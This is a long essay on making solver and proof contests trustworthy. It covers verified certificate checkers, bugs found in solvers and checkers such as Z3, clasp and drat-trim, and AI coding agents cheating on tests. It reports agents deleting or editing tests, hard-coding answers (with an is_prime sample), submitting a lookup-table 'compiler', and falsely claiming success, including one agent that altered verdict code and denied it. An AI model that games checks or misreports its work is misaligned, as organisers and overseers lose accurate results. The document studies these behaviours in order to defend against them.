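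Proof checking seems to reduce the performance of parallel solvers more. SAtRes, the research group behind the solver Mallob, writes in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that its variant with real-time proof checking did much worse in the SAT Competition than its winning entry. The variant also used a different solver internally, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

An uncertified answer is not necessarily wrong. *Climbing the SkyLadder* (2026), which proves a lower bound for a geometric problem from quantum theory, reports that Lean twice rejected certificates written by an AI agent's program. In one case, the program had used clauses that it did not print. The certificates were incomplete, but the search behind them was sound. In *The Refutation Gap* (2026), a project on optimal circuits, about 3% of the proofs at first seemed to fail. The project's own test scripts had caused these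 failures, which was discovered only when somebody rechecked the stored proofs. An organiser should therefore keep the certificates and rerun failed checks with a longer time limit before accusing an entrant of a wrong answer.

SMT solvers face weaker checks. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) lists five tracks. One validates the solutions that solvers return, but none validates proofs of unsatisfiability. Time is one obstacle to more checking, since the 2025 contest already took almost ten years of processor time. Entrants can still check their own results. SMTInterpol's developers write that their 2026 entry checks its proofs and most of its solutions before it answers.

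In some contests, even checking a "satisfiable" answer requires a solver. CHC-COMP, for example, tests solvers that find conditions that hold throughout a program's run. Such a condition covers infinitely many cases, so nobody can check it by putting in values. The organisers accept the condition if an SMT solver answers "unsatisfiable" to a new SMT formula built from it, and that answer is the hard one to check.

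### Six solvers with the same wrong answer

Without certificates, organisers compare solvers with each other. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (2026) shows that several solvers can give the same wrong answer. The solvers in this event handle formulas that contain "for all" and "there is", which can express that a player has a winning strategy. In a test run on a formula from the game Connect Four, six solvers answered "unsatisfiable" and others disagreed. The organisers then used the solver DepQBF to produce a certificate, which proved the formula satisfiable, and disqualified all six. They later disqualified two solvers that had contradicted verified results in several cases, and another after a discrepancy turned up in a separate track.

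A majority vote would have counted those six wrong answers as six pieces of evidence. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025), a report on contests in which solvers count the solutions of a formula, rejects majority decisions because solvers that use the same technique may share a bug. After the contest, the organisers found bugs in some solvers on formulas that it had not included. For future contests, the report suggests fuzzing the solvers, checking proofs where possible and disqualifying any exact solver that gives a wrong count.

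Disqualifications are not unusual. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2025) disqualified 6 of 67 solver versions, even though entrants could submit up to three bug fixes. More versions were probably faulty, since a wrong "unsatisfiable" goes unnoticed when no other solver finds a solution.

### Two verified checkers for every certificate

Philipp built a system that accepts a solver's answer only with a certificate. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications.

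For each kind of certificate, the agents first wrote a specification in Isabelle and proved that an accepted certificate guarantees the claimed result. Isabelle then generated a reference checker from this work. Other agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and used Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. After review, the system freezes each specification so that the agents working from it can't weaken it to make their task easier. The attack rehearsal showed that this safeguard needed repairs.

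The agents also changed Z3 so that it writes a certificate with every "unsatisfiable" answer. An SMT formula can contain more than true/false variables, so LRAT steps are not enough. Suppose a formula requires that a = b, that a has property p, and that b doesn't. The certificate needs an extra step stating that equal objects have the same properties, and the rest is ordinary LRAT reasoning. For linear inequalities, Z3 lists a multiplier for each one such that the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction. For example, x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1 and −x − y ≥ −1, each multiplied by 1, add up to 0 ≥ 1. If Z3 cannot justify a step, it writes a "hole" into the certificate, and the checkers reject any refutation that depends on one.

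Philipp tested the system on all 3,726 queries that Verus sends to Z3 for 20 Rust packages. Both checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them. The other 16 involve arithmetic on fixed-length strings of bits, and a separate Isabelle checker accepted those.

The result is less general than it sounds, because 3,533 of the queries, about 95%, come from the system's own three Rust checkers. The remaining 193 come from 17 small examples, nine from an earlier tutorial by Philipp and eight that an agent wrote to explore Verus's features before the agents designed the format. None of the code comes from a third party. The system also can't certify some queries, such as those that use text strings or Z3's theory of arrays. As Philipp writes, the sample shows that the format covers the code it was built for, but can't be used to estimate coverage for other Verus programs. An organiser would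 have to try the system on typical entries before relying on it.

Verus verified the Rust checkers using Z3, and those checkers now check Z3's answers, including its answers to queries about the checkers themselves. The Isabelle reference checkers keep this from being circular, because they must accept the same certificates and their correctness doesn't depend on Verus or Z3.

The extra time would be acceptable for most contests. Checking all the queries took 1,345 seconds on a laptop, and Verus had taken 1,405. The ratio varies a lot, though. For the largest of the three checkers, Verus took 75 seconds and the certificate check took 545. Philipp describes these timings as rough, since other work was running on the machine.

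Even a verified checker can print the wrong verdict. In a test of an early version, a program swapped the checker's final commands for accepting and rejecting. Verus still verified the altered checker, which then printed "verified" for every certificate it should have rejected. The agents have since extended the proof to cover the choice of command.

### Faults in three checkers and five solvers

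While testing the new checkers, Philipp and the agents found faults in eight existing programs. They compared these programs with the verified checkers, with the solver cvc5, and with exhaustive searches of small problems. Each example below has a solution, so the answer "unsatisfiable" is wrong in every row:

| Program | Problem and a solution | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-check (checker) | "x or y" and "¬x or y"; y = true | Accepts a one-line "proof" without any hints |
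| lrat-trim 0.2.0 (checker) | "x or ¬x" and "¬x"; x = false | Accepts a "proof" in which the first clause forces x to be true |
| drat-trim (checker) | Variable 8 is true and variable 010 is false | Reads 010 as an octal number, which is 8, and sees a contradiction |
| Z3 | A set B within {0, 1, 2, 3} contains 0, and B ∪ B has four elements; B = {0, 1, 2, 3} | Answers "unsatisfiable" |
| clasp | A small rule program with solutions {b} and {b, c} | Answers "unsatisfiable" |
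| Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 | An expression that defines a new `a` and refers to an older `a`; the older `a` is 0 | Confuse the two and answer "unsatisfiable" |
| Sundance | x = 1, withdrawn, then x = 2; x = 2 | Ignores the withdrawal and answers "unsatisfiable" |

The examples are small enough that a reader can confirm most of them by hand. A single solution refutes a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer, though inspection cannot confirm a correct one.

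The fault in lrat-check, which comes with drat-trim, is the most embarrassing because the program's only purpose is to check hints. Philipp's tests produced 229 "proofs" of this kind that the program wrongly accepted. Somebody had already reported the fault and proposed a fix.

Clasp, which solves problems written in a rule-based language for planning and search, can also report a wrong optimum. In one example it reported a minimum of (1, 2), where the first number has priority. The true minimum is (1, −2), which clasp finds with a different setting. If a contest pays for a proof that no better solution exists, the organiser could end up paying the prize for a wrong answer like this.

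Most of these faults are hard for an entrant to exploit. The clasp fault occurs only when somebody bypasses the program that usually prepares clasp's input. One Z3 fault involves finite sets, which Verus never uses. Another involves integer division and appears only with special settings that Verus does not use. The drat-trim fault matters to a judge who treats drat-trim's verdict as final. If drat-trim only supplies hints to a verified checker that reads 010 as 10, the checker will find no contradiction and reject the proof.

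Philipp reported the faults in drat-trim, lrat-trim, Sundance, Z3 and clasp on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both reported faults, and Z3's had closed all three reports, two with a fix. The development version of lrat-trim already rejected the bad proof, and Sundance's maintainers planned a fix. No one had yet replied about drat-trim. Bitwuzla's maintainers had fixed its fault in version 0.10.0, while Boolector is no longer maintained. If an organiser freezes the software at the start of a long contest, its known bugs stay in place, so the rules should allow updates and rechecks.

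### What fuzzing can and cannot find

Researchers have fuzzed SMT solvers for years, looking for crashes and wrong answers. Philipp cites 2020 work by Winterer, Zhang and Su, who found dozens of soundness bugs, most of them in Z3. *Once4All* (2025), which used GPT-4 to help write programs that generate formulas, mentions about 3,700 formulas that had triggered bugs in solvers such as Z3 and cvc5. That number is not a count of soundness bugs, and it describes old versions. Z3 is also a popular target for fuzzing, so its long record of bugs doesn't show that it is less reliable than a solver few people have tested.

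A fuzzer needs a way to recognise a wrong answer. Once4All reports a soundness bug when one solver answers "satisfiable" and another answers "unsatisfiable" for the same formula. This works well unless both solvers make the same mistake. Boolector and Bitwuzla share developers, and for some formulas both confuse the old and new `a` in the same way, so comparing only these two would not reveal the error.

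Fuzzing also finds bugs outside the solver. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recounts how randomly generated C programs exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code. Frama-C also exposed bugs in the generator, whose programs sometimes broke the rules of C. Other researchers fuzzed Dafny's verifier and its compiler. A compiler bug is particularly hard to notice because Dafny may correctly verify the source code and then compile it into a program that does something else. If a contest rewards working software, the organiser should therefore also test the compiled program.

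### Valid certificates for the wrong formula

The Sundance fault differs from the others in the table because its certificate is valid. In SMT input, the command `push` opens a block of temporary assertions, and `pop` discards them. In Philipp's example, the file asserts x = 1 inside such a block, closes the block and then asserts x = 2. Only x = 2 still applies when the solver has to answer, so the problem is satisfiable. Sundance ignores `push` and `pop` and correctly proves that x = 1 and x = 2 contradict each other. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepts the certificate, but Sundance has refuted a different problem from the one in the file.

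A checker can prevent this only if it reads the original file itself. Philipp's SMT checkers do, and they accept a refutation only if every assumption in it is in force at that point. The program that reads the file is therefore part of the trusted base. For most SMT queries, the system runs two such programs and compares their results, because a reviewer had found a case where two components read the same symbol differently and a false proof was accepted.

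The file can also be wrong before it reaches the solver. Verus translates Rust code through two intermediate languages, VIR and AIR, and then into SMT formulas. Philipp's system checks the last translation, from AIR to SMT, separately for each query. It derives the expected formula from the AIR version, compares it with the formula Verus sent to Z3, and certifies the exact text that was sent. Gladshtein and Leino's proof for B3, by contrast, covers one stage for all inputs. Neither project verifies the stage that starts from the source program.

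Philipp knows of three bugs in the early stages of the Verus version used for the project. Two let a program define a type in terms of itself in a way that Verus should forbid, and the third makes a tactic treat two different bit-shift expressions as equal. With any of the three, an entrant can prove a false claim in ordinary-looking code, with no `assume` or `external_body`. Verus sends Z3 an unsatisfiable formula, Z3 gives the right answer, and Philipp's system certifies it. The system itself is safe, because each certificate also has to pass a checker that doesn't depend on Verus, but the organiser of a Verus contest has no such independent check on the entrant's program. Few honest entries will need the affected features, so the organiser can forbid them until Verus has fixed the bugs.

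Mathematicians who use SAT solvers face the same problem when they write the translation themselves. *Happy Ending* proves that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The solver shows only that certain lists of clauses have no solution, so the proof also depends on the clauses describing the geometry correctly. The project checked the solver's certificates, validated the shortcuts it had used to simplify the formula, and confirmed that the cases it had split the problem into covered every possibility.

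*The Refutation Gap* does something similar for claims that a circuit is the best possible. Each claim needs a circuit of cost m, which Lean verifies, and a refutation of the formula that describes a circuit of cost m − 1. For the refutation, the project used to accept the solver's answer alone, but it now requires a certificate, which drat-trim checks. This catches a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer, but not a formula that accidentally rules out some valid circuits, because such a formula may really be unsatisfiable.

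An organiser can test for that kind of mistake with a smaller case whose answer is known. For the hexagon problem, mathematicians know a set of 29 points without an empty hexagon. If the organiser encodes the problem for 29 points in the same way and the solver proves the formula unsatisfiable, its constraints are too strict, even if verified checkers accept the certificate.

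## AI agents that alter tests or scoring

All the checks so far work only if they run on the organiser's own files. But AI agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) often work in the same folder as the tests that determine their score. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses a typical set-up, in which the agent can edit all four files: the problem, the agent's solution, a list of test cases, and a script that runs the solution on them.

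The score then depends only on whether the script reports success. An agent can achieve that by solving the problem, but also by deleting the test cases that fail or changing the script so that it always prints "passed". It can also edit the build files, which determine which files the compiler reads and which tests run. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, mention a case reported by METR, an independent evaluator, in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that tells the time in order to trick a scoring program.

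### Edited tests, special cases and false reports

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and one of the tests wrongly requires that 7 not be prime. An agent can pass by editing that test. It can also leave the test alone and add a special case to the program:

```
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 7:
        return False
    return n > 1 and all(n % d for d in range(2, n))
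```

If an agent edits the test file, an organiser can detect the change by comparing the file with the original. That comparison won't reveal code that treats the test inputs as a special case, because the test file itself hasn't changed.

In a proof contest, the equivalent of editing a test is weakening the statement, as in the earlier example where an entry changes `37 < large` to `3 < large`. Special-casing is much harder than with a test suite, where a program can store the expected answers for a limited number of inputs. A specification normally covers every possible input, so no finite table of answers can satisfy it. The exception is a statement that covers only a fixed list of cases, like two of the multiplication "missions" that Mickus and Petkevičius audited.

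An agent can also misreport success, whether or not it changes any tests or statements. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of this in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format removed one that kept failing and then reported that it had converted the tests. A false report affects a contest only if the scoring relies on it.

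### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured cheating by giving agents tasks they could not complete honestly. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and had a language model alter the tests. The "one-off" version of each task changes one test to require a wrong result, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts a correct one. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were told to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions.

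GPT-5 was the most capable of the eight models tested, all from 2025. It cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. In one task, two tests required the same error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string.

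These rates don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, where they can pass honestly. Some of the edits were arguably helpful. Gabor and colleagues point out that a programmer might want an agent to correct a wrong test, even though the instructions forbade it. But cheating on such a task can also do damage. Biyani and Dvijotham show a patch in which an agent removed a security defence that the task had explicitly asked it to preserve. The altered test passed, and the agent reported that all tests passed.

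Zhong and colleagues also changed the instructions and the rules for submitting:

| Change | Tasks (conflicting version) | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task for a human and quit | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
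| Option to flag the task for a human and quit | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The stricter instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short, self-contained problems but had much less effect in large software projects. In those projects, letting agents opt out of a task worked better than stricter instructions for the two OpenAI models, but it made far less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

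Hiding the tests from the agents also cut cheating to almost zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access stopped agents from editing the tests, which was Opus 4.1's main method of cheating, but not from writing special cases for them or using objects that compare equal to everything.

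### Cheating on problems with a solution

Zhong and colleagues test whether a model will cheat when it has no honest way to pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* distinguishes this from whether a model takes shortcuts when an honest solution exists, as it does for most contest problems. Gabor and colleagues come closer to the second question. They gave three commercial agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and ten minutes for each. The tests were clear on 145 of the problems, but on the other nine they rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem.

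| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Modified the test file, clear problems | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Submitted a partial solution that exploits patterns in the tests, clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

If partial solutions don't count as cheating, the agents cheated in 5 of 435 attempts at clear problems and in 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous ones. Gabor and colleagues did not vary the instructions or the agents' access to files, so this contrast is the most useful result for an organiser. Only nine problems were ambiguous, but the difference is large. Repairing faulty tests before the contest opens removes much of the reason to cheat, and it can be cheap. Biyani and Dvijotham's SpecGuard cost an average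 of $0.26 per task with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A compiler that looks up the answers

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers much larger programs, with 30 tasks ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents can see tests for each feature, but a second, hidden set tests the same features in combination. A correct program should pass both sets, so the gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

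The agents included Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and a third agent with several other models. Nearly all passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

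In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looks up its input in the table. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the run kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. Anyone who generates many entries and submits the one with the best score can select a cheat in the same way.

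Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too broad, because they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest but weak programmer who could see only the visible tests might produce the same result. The gap is therefore a good measure of how misleading a score is, but not of how often agents cheat.

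When the agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points.

### Where current models stand

Most of these results come from older models. Gabor and colleagues later compared ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in the same set-up. Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones, but across all developers there was no significant trend over time. Newer models also solve more of the problems, so they may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

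Figures for more recent Claude models suggest further improvement. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's tests on impossible coding problems, where Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of problems and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports results from HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark whose tasks contain tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

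Some evidence goes against this trend. Biyani and Dvijotham say that GPT-5.6 Sol "cheats" on 81% of SWE-bench, presumably meaning tasks with altered tests, but they do not describe how they measured this. These sources use such different tasks that their figures can't be compared directly. Together, they tentatively suggest that the newest Claude models cheat less than their predecessors but still cheat fairly often when a task is impossible or a shortcut is tempting.

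A low cheating rate in a test may also not carry over to other settings. In one HoneyBench task, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice. Anthropic's report gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A contest is openly a test, so the lower rate might apply there, but peralice calls these results very tentative.

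In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether agents still look for the answer when they can't reach it. Nearly every model did, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix or the file system for hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, whereas Zhong and colleagues had found more cheating on easy tasks. The two results may be compatible, because Gui counted attempts, while Zhong and colleagues counted only successful cheating, which can require understanding the task well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

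Gui argues that training in environments where answers leak teaches agents to look for them. Two results fit this explanation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), as cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. In Tan's Dafny study, training taught a model to return constants.

Agents can also pick up shortcuts from each other. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which agents were told not to bypass a defective test and could report it instead. In one experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rules, versus 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. Opus 5.5 was an exception and identified the defective test in all 84 trials where it saw such a shortcut. An organiser who publishes accepted entries during a contest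 should therefore remove invalid ones quickly.

### Do agents exploit proof checkers unasked?

The coding experiments show that agents often break explicit rules without being asked. It is less clear whether they also exploit bugs in proof checkers. De Moura wrote in March 2026 that AI systems sometimes exploit implementation bugs, but Breitner had seen no agent try this unasked in Lean by December. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which somebody made an agent look sneaky.

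Whether the two claims conflict depends on what counts as a case. On a strict definition, the checker has to accept something it should reject, and the cause has to be a bug, not a documented feature or a weak statement. Nobody may have asked the agent to look for bugs, and there has to be some evidence that it was trying to use one. Examples from earlier sections each fall short of this definition:

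| Example | Did a bug in Lean cause it? | Did the agent act unasked? | Is there evidence of an attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2's `apply?` proofs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Axioms hidden from a word search on FormalQualBench | No, the search missed them | Apparently | Yes |
| The `implemented_by` trick in Vero | No, this is a Lean feature | Apparently | Unclear |
| Kernel bugs that Hulin and Selsam found with AI models | Yes | No, they were looking for bugs | Yes |

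An accepted proof alone doesn't show what the agent was asked to do or what it was trying to do. A judge would need the instructions and the transcript to determine this for an AI-assisted result such as Kumar's Collatz "disproof".

If "exploit" only means benefiting from a bug, the `apply?` proofs are enough to support de Moura's claim. Zhong and colleagues mention a 1998 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm exploited a bug in this sense. It had to land a simulated aircraft, and it got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and became zero. Breitner's claim is narrower because it concerns agents that try to exploit bugs in Lean. The two claims conflict only if de Moura meant that agents had deliberately attacked Lean without being asked.

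Breitner works on Lean, so he would probably have heard of a clear case. But he can only report what he has seen, and an exploit would go unnoticed if nobody rechecked the proof. Researchers could test this better by adapting the design of Zhong and colleagues. They would give agents a false theorem and a version of Lean with a known kernel bug, and tell them to report any theorem they believe to be false. Every accepted proof would be an exploit, and the transcripts would help to show whether it was deliberate.

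Without such a test, we can infer little from the lack of cases. Exploiting a kernel bug takes far more work than editing one line of a test, so it is not surprising that the coding experiments found so much more cheating. The bug searches of summer 2026 showed that models can find kernel bugs when asked. Agents may have left these bugs alone so far because they had easier ways to score.

### Protections and their costs

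Telling agents not to cheat is the easiest protection, but it is unreliable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure. Organisers should give clear instructions but not depend on them.

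Making statements and tests read-only stops agents from editing them and does little to hinder honest entrants. In the proving system that Ganguly and colleagues built, agents can't change the theorem they have to prove or anything before it, and the system still proved 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems. The main disadvantage is that an agent can't fix a statement that is wrong, so it needs another way to respond. Ganguly and colleagues also accept a proof that the statement is false. Coding agents can be given the option to flag a task for a human. Zhong and colleagues found that this option only slightly reduced performance on the original tasks, though someone has to review the flags.

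Hidden tests catch most solutions that special-case the visible tests, but they deprive honest agents of useful feedback and produce false alarms. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were cheats, three were partial solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other partial solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones. A failed hidden test is therefore a reason to read the code, but not to disqualify the entrant. The organiser should keep hidden tests off the agent's machine, since Gui's agents went looking for them. A proof contest rarely needs hidden tests, because an agent can't succeed by memorising answers when the statement to be proved covers every input.

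Scoring in a separate, clean environment protects against more kinds of tampering. The organiser copies only the solution or proof out of the agent's workspace and scores it with fresh copies of the tests, build files and tools. Nothing else the agent changed can then affect the score, including changes nobody thought to look for. This also avoids punishing harmless changes. For example, Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after solving the problem correctly, apparently because its training had taught it to clean up. Vero's grader and Comparator already work much like this.

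A clean environment takes extra time because the organiser has to rebuild each entry. Honest entries can fail if they depend on software that the agent installed in its own workspace. Publishing the scoring environment in advance, without the hidden tests, lets entrants find such problems themselves. A clean environment doesn't remove special cases, since these are part of the submitted solution.

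Finally, the score should depend on the submitted files, not on the agent's description of them. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. Fable 5.2 misdescribed some of its HoneyBench solutions, giving numbers that differed slightly from those in its code. peralice at first believed the descriptions and suspected that the graders had made a mistake.

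Reading code takes longer than reading a summary, so organisers may want an AI judge to help. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 missed none of the known cases of cheating on the clear problems and raised one false alarm, but the whole data set had only 12 cases of cheating. The judges that Zhong and colleagues tested found 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one SWE-bench task, the agent had to stop using outdated names for two database settings, but an altered test required the program to prefer an old name. The agent followed the test and justified this as "backward compatibility", and the judge, Claude Opus 4, accepted the explanation. A judge is less likely to make this mistake if it compares the code with the task before reading the agent's explanation.

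## Rules, rehearsal and the review of a winning entry

Most of the safeguards described so far are programs, and they protect a contest only if the organiser runs them on every entry. The organiser also needs rules for questions that no program can settle, such as who gets the prize when somebody solves a misstated problem. Those rules are much easier to agree on before anyone stands to gain from them.

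### Before the contest opens

The organiser should publish a list of everything that has to be right for an accepted entry to count. Philipp calls such a list a trust manifest. It names every bypass in the proofs, the unverified programs that read input files, the code that prints the verdict and each tool whose output nobody checks, and it gives a reason for each item. A scanner compares the bypasses in the code with the list and reports an error if they differ. The list also shows reviewers where to spend their time. Philipp's agents wrote 87,245 lines of Rust for the three verified checkers, but a person has to review only 2,546 lines of Isabelle specification and 2,538 lines that restate it for Verus.

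In a Lean contest, the list would include the challenge file, the definitions it uses, Comparator and its export tool, the kernels, the sandbox and the computer they run on. If entrants write programs, Lean's compiler and runtime belong on it too.

Next, the organiser records the exact version of each item and publishes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes when anyone alters the file. The versions of Lean, Comparator and the export tool have to match, or the judge stops with an error unrelated to the proof. The organiser should keep a copy of the hashes where the judging machine cannot change it. In Philipp's system, the agents' account has access to both the frozen files and the list of hashes, so an agent could change a file and update its hash to match.

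Somebody must still be able to correct a mistake in a statement. Philipp's agents may report, with evidence, that a frozen specification is unworkable, but they may not edit it. A contest could let anyone report a mistake and require two named people to approve the correction. The organiser would then give the statement a new version number, repeat the earlier tests, and judge each entry against the version current when it arrived.

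Finally, the organiser submits some entries that the judge must reject. Lean offers the Kernel Arena's 97 invalid proofs as a download, but these test only the kernel. For the comparison of statements, Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example:

```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := Nat.mul
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The top line makes `+` mean multiplication. The file passed Lean's build, lean4checker and `#print axioms`, and Lean still displayed the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. If the challenge is to prove `1 + 0 = 0`, Comparator should reject this entry.

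The organiser also needs some valid entries, since a judge that rejects everything would pass a test made only of bad ones. It is also worth checking why each bad entry failed. Philipp's agents once built a comparison that compared no files because the file names were wrong. In another case, a rejected certificate seemed to have been accepted because a script passed the checker's output to a second program and read that program's exit status instead of the checker's. A contest script with the same mistake could accept every entry.

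### The attack rehearsal

Philipp tested the whole system in this way. The original plan was to have AI agents try to deceive it, but the models' safety training made them refuse or stop. One of them had already changed the code that prints the verdict, and its final report stated that it had created nothing. Philipp then switched to a fixed catalogue of planted defects, which went through the same gates as real work:

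| Planted defect | Number | Passed at first | Passed after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate for a formula that has a solution | 5 | 0 | – |
| Error in the translation from Verus to Z3 | 39 | 0 | – |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden bypass | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Vacuous test | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Altered printed verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers stopped all 44 defects aimed at the certificate checker and the translation, but 14 of the 17 aimed at the surrounding rules got through. Those rules were enforced by ordinary scripts that had never been exposed to this kind of attack.

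Most of the gaps were simple. The guard for frozen specifications stopped agents from changing the files with their editing tools but not with shell commands. The scanner for bypasses missed an `assume(false)` in a file with an unusual extension and an `external_body` split across two lines. Nothing checked whether the tests were meaningful, so an empty test and one that compared a file with itself both passed.

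The altered verdicts took two rounds to fix. In the original attack, setting an environment variable made the checker print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. Verus could not detect this because the printing code was part of the trusted base. Philipp's agents then recorded a hash of each trusted function. An outside reviewer bypassed these hashes, first by hiding the trigger in a helper function and again by weakening the condition for calling the function that accepts a proof. The hashes now cover whole files.

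The table omits another gap. The program that validates the translation caught every planted error, but no rule required anyone to run it. The agents ran it because their instructions told them to, and they had never run it on the SMT checker. A contest could easily have the same problem if a volunteer has to remember to start the second kernel. The scoring program should record a result only after it has received a report from every required check on that exact entry.

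The zeros in the last column show only that the fixes stop the attacks they were written for. The agent that managed the project also wrote most of the catalogue, so an attack it did not think of is missing from both the catalogue and the defences. Both of the outside reviewer's attacks got past the fix in place at the time. Two attacks are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are a good reason to ask an outsider to attack the judge before the contest opens.

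A list of rule violations also cannot cover behaviour that the rules permit. The specification of Philipp's LRAT checker requires that every accepted formula has no solution, but it does not require the checker to accept valid certificates. A checker could therefore meet the specification and still contain a hidden trigger that makes it reject certain valid certificates. In a contest, somebody could use such a trigger to make a rival's correct entry fail. The organiser can reduce this risk by rechecking rejected entries with a different checker when an entrant appeals.

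### Six reviews of one specification

The specification for the translation from Verus to Z3 went through six independent reviews before Philipp's agents froze it, and it failed four of them. The automatic validator reported complete success every time, but it relied on that specification and so could not detect errors in it.

The reviewers found the errors by constructing counterexamples. Some of these showed that the specification allowed false axioms. In the fourth round, a reviewer wrote a file with an unusual symbol that the validator's and the SMT checker's readers split up differently. The system then reported a false claim as both validated and certified. After the fix, the agents compared the two readers on a million random inputs and a million altered files, and found no further differences.

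A review of another file reader, for queries about fixed-length numbers, found no mistake in it but showed that its tests were weak. Of 18 deliberately broken versions, 15 passed the agents' tests, and three of these 15 could have led to false results. One of the three confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18 broken versions.

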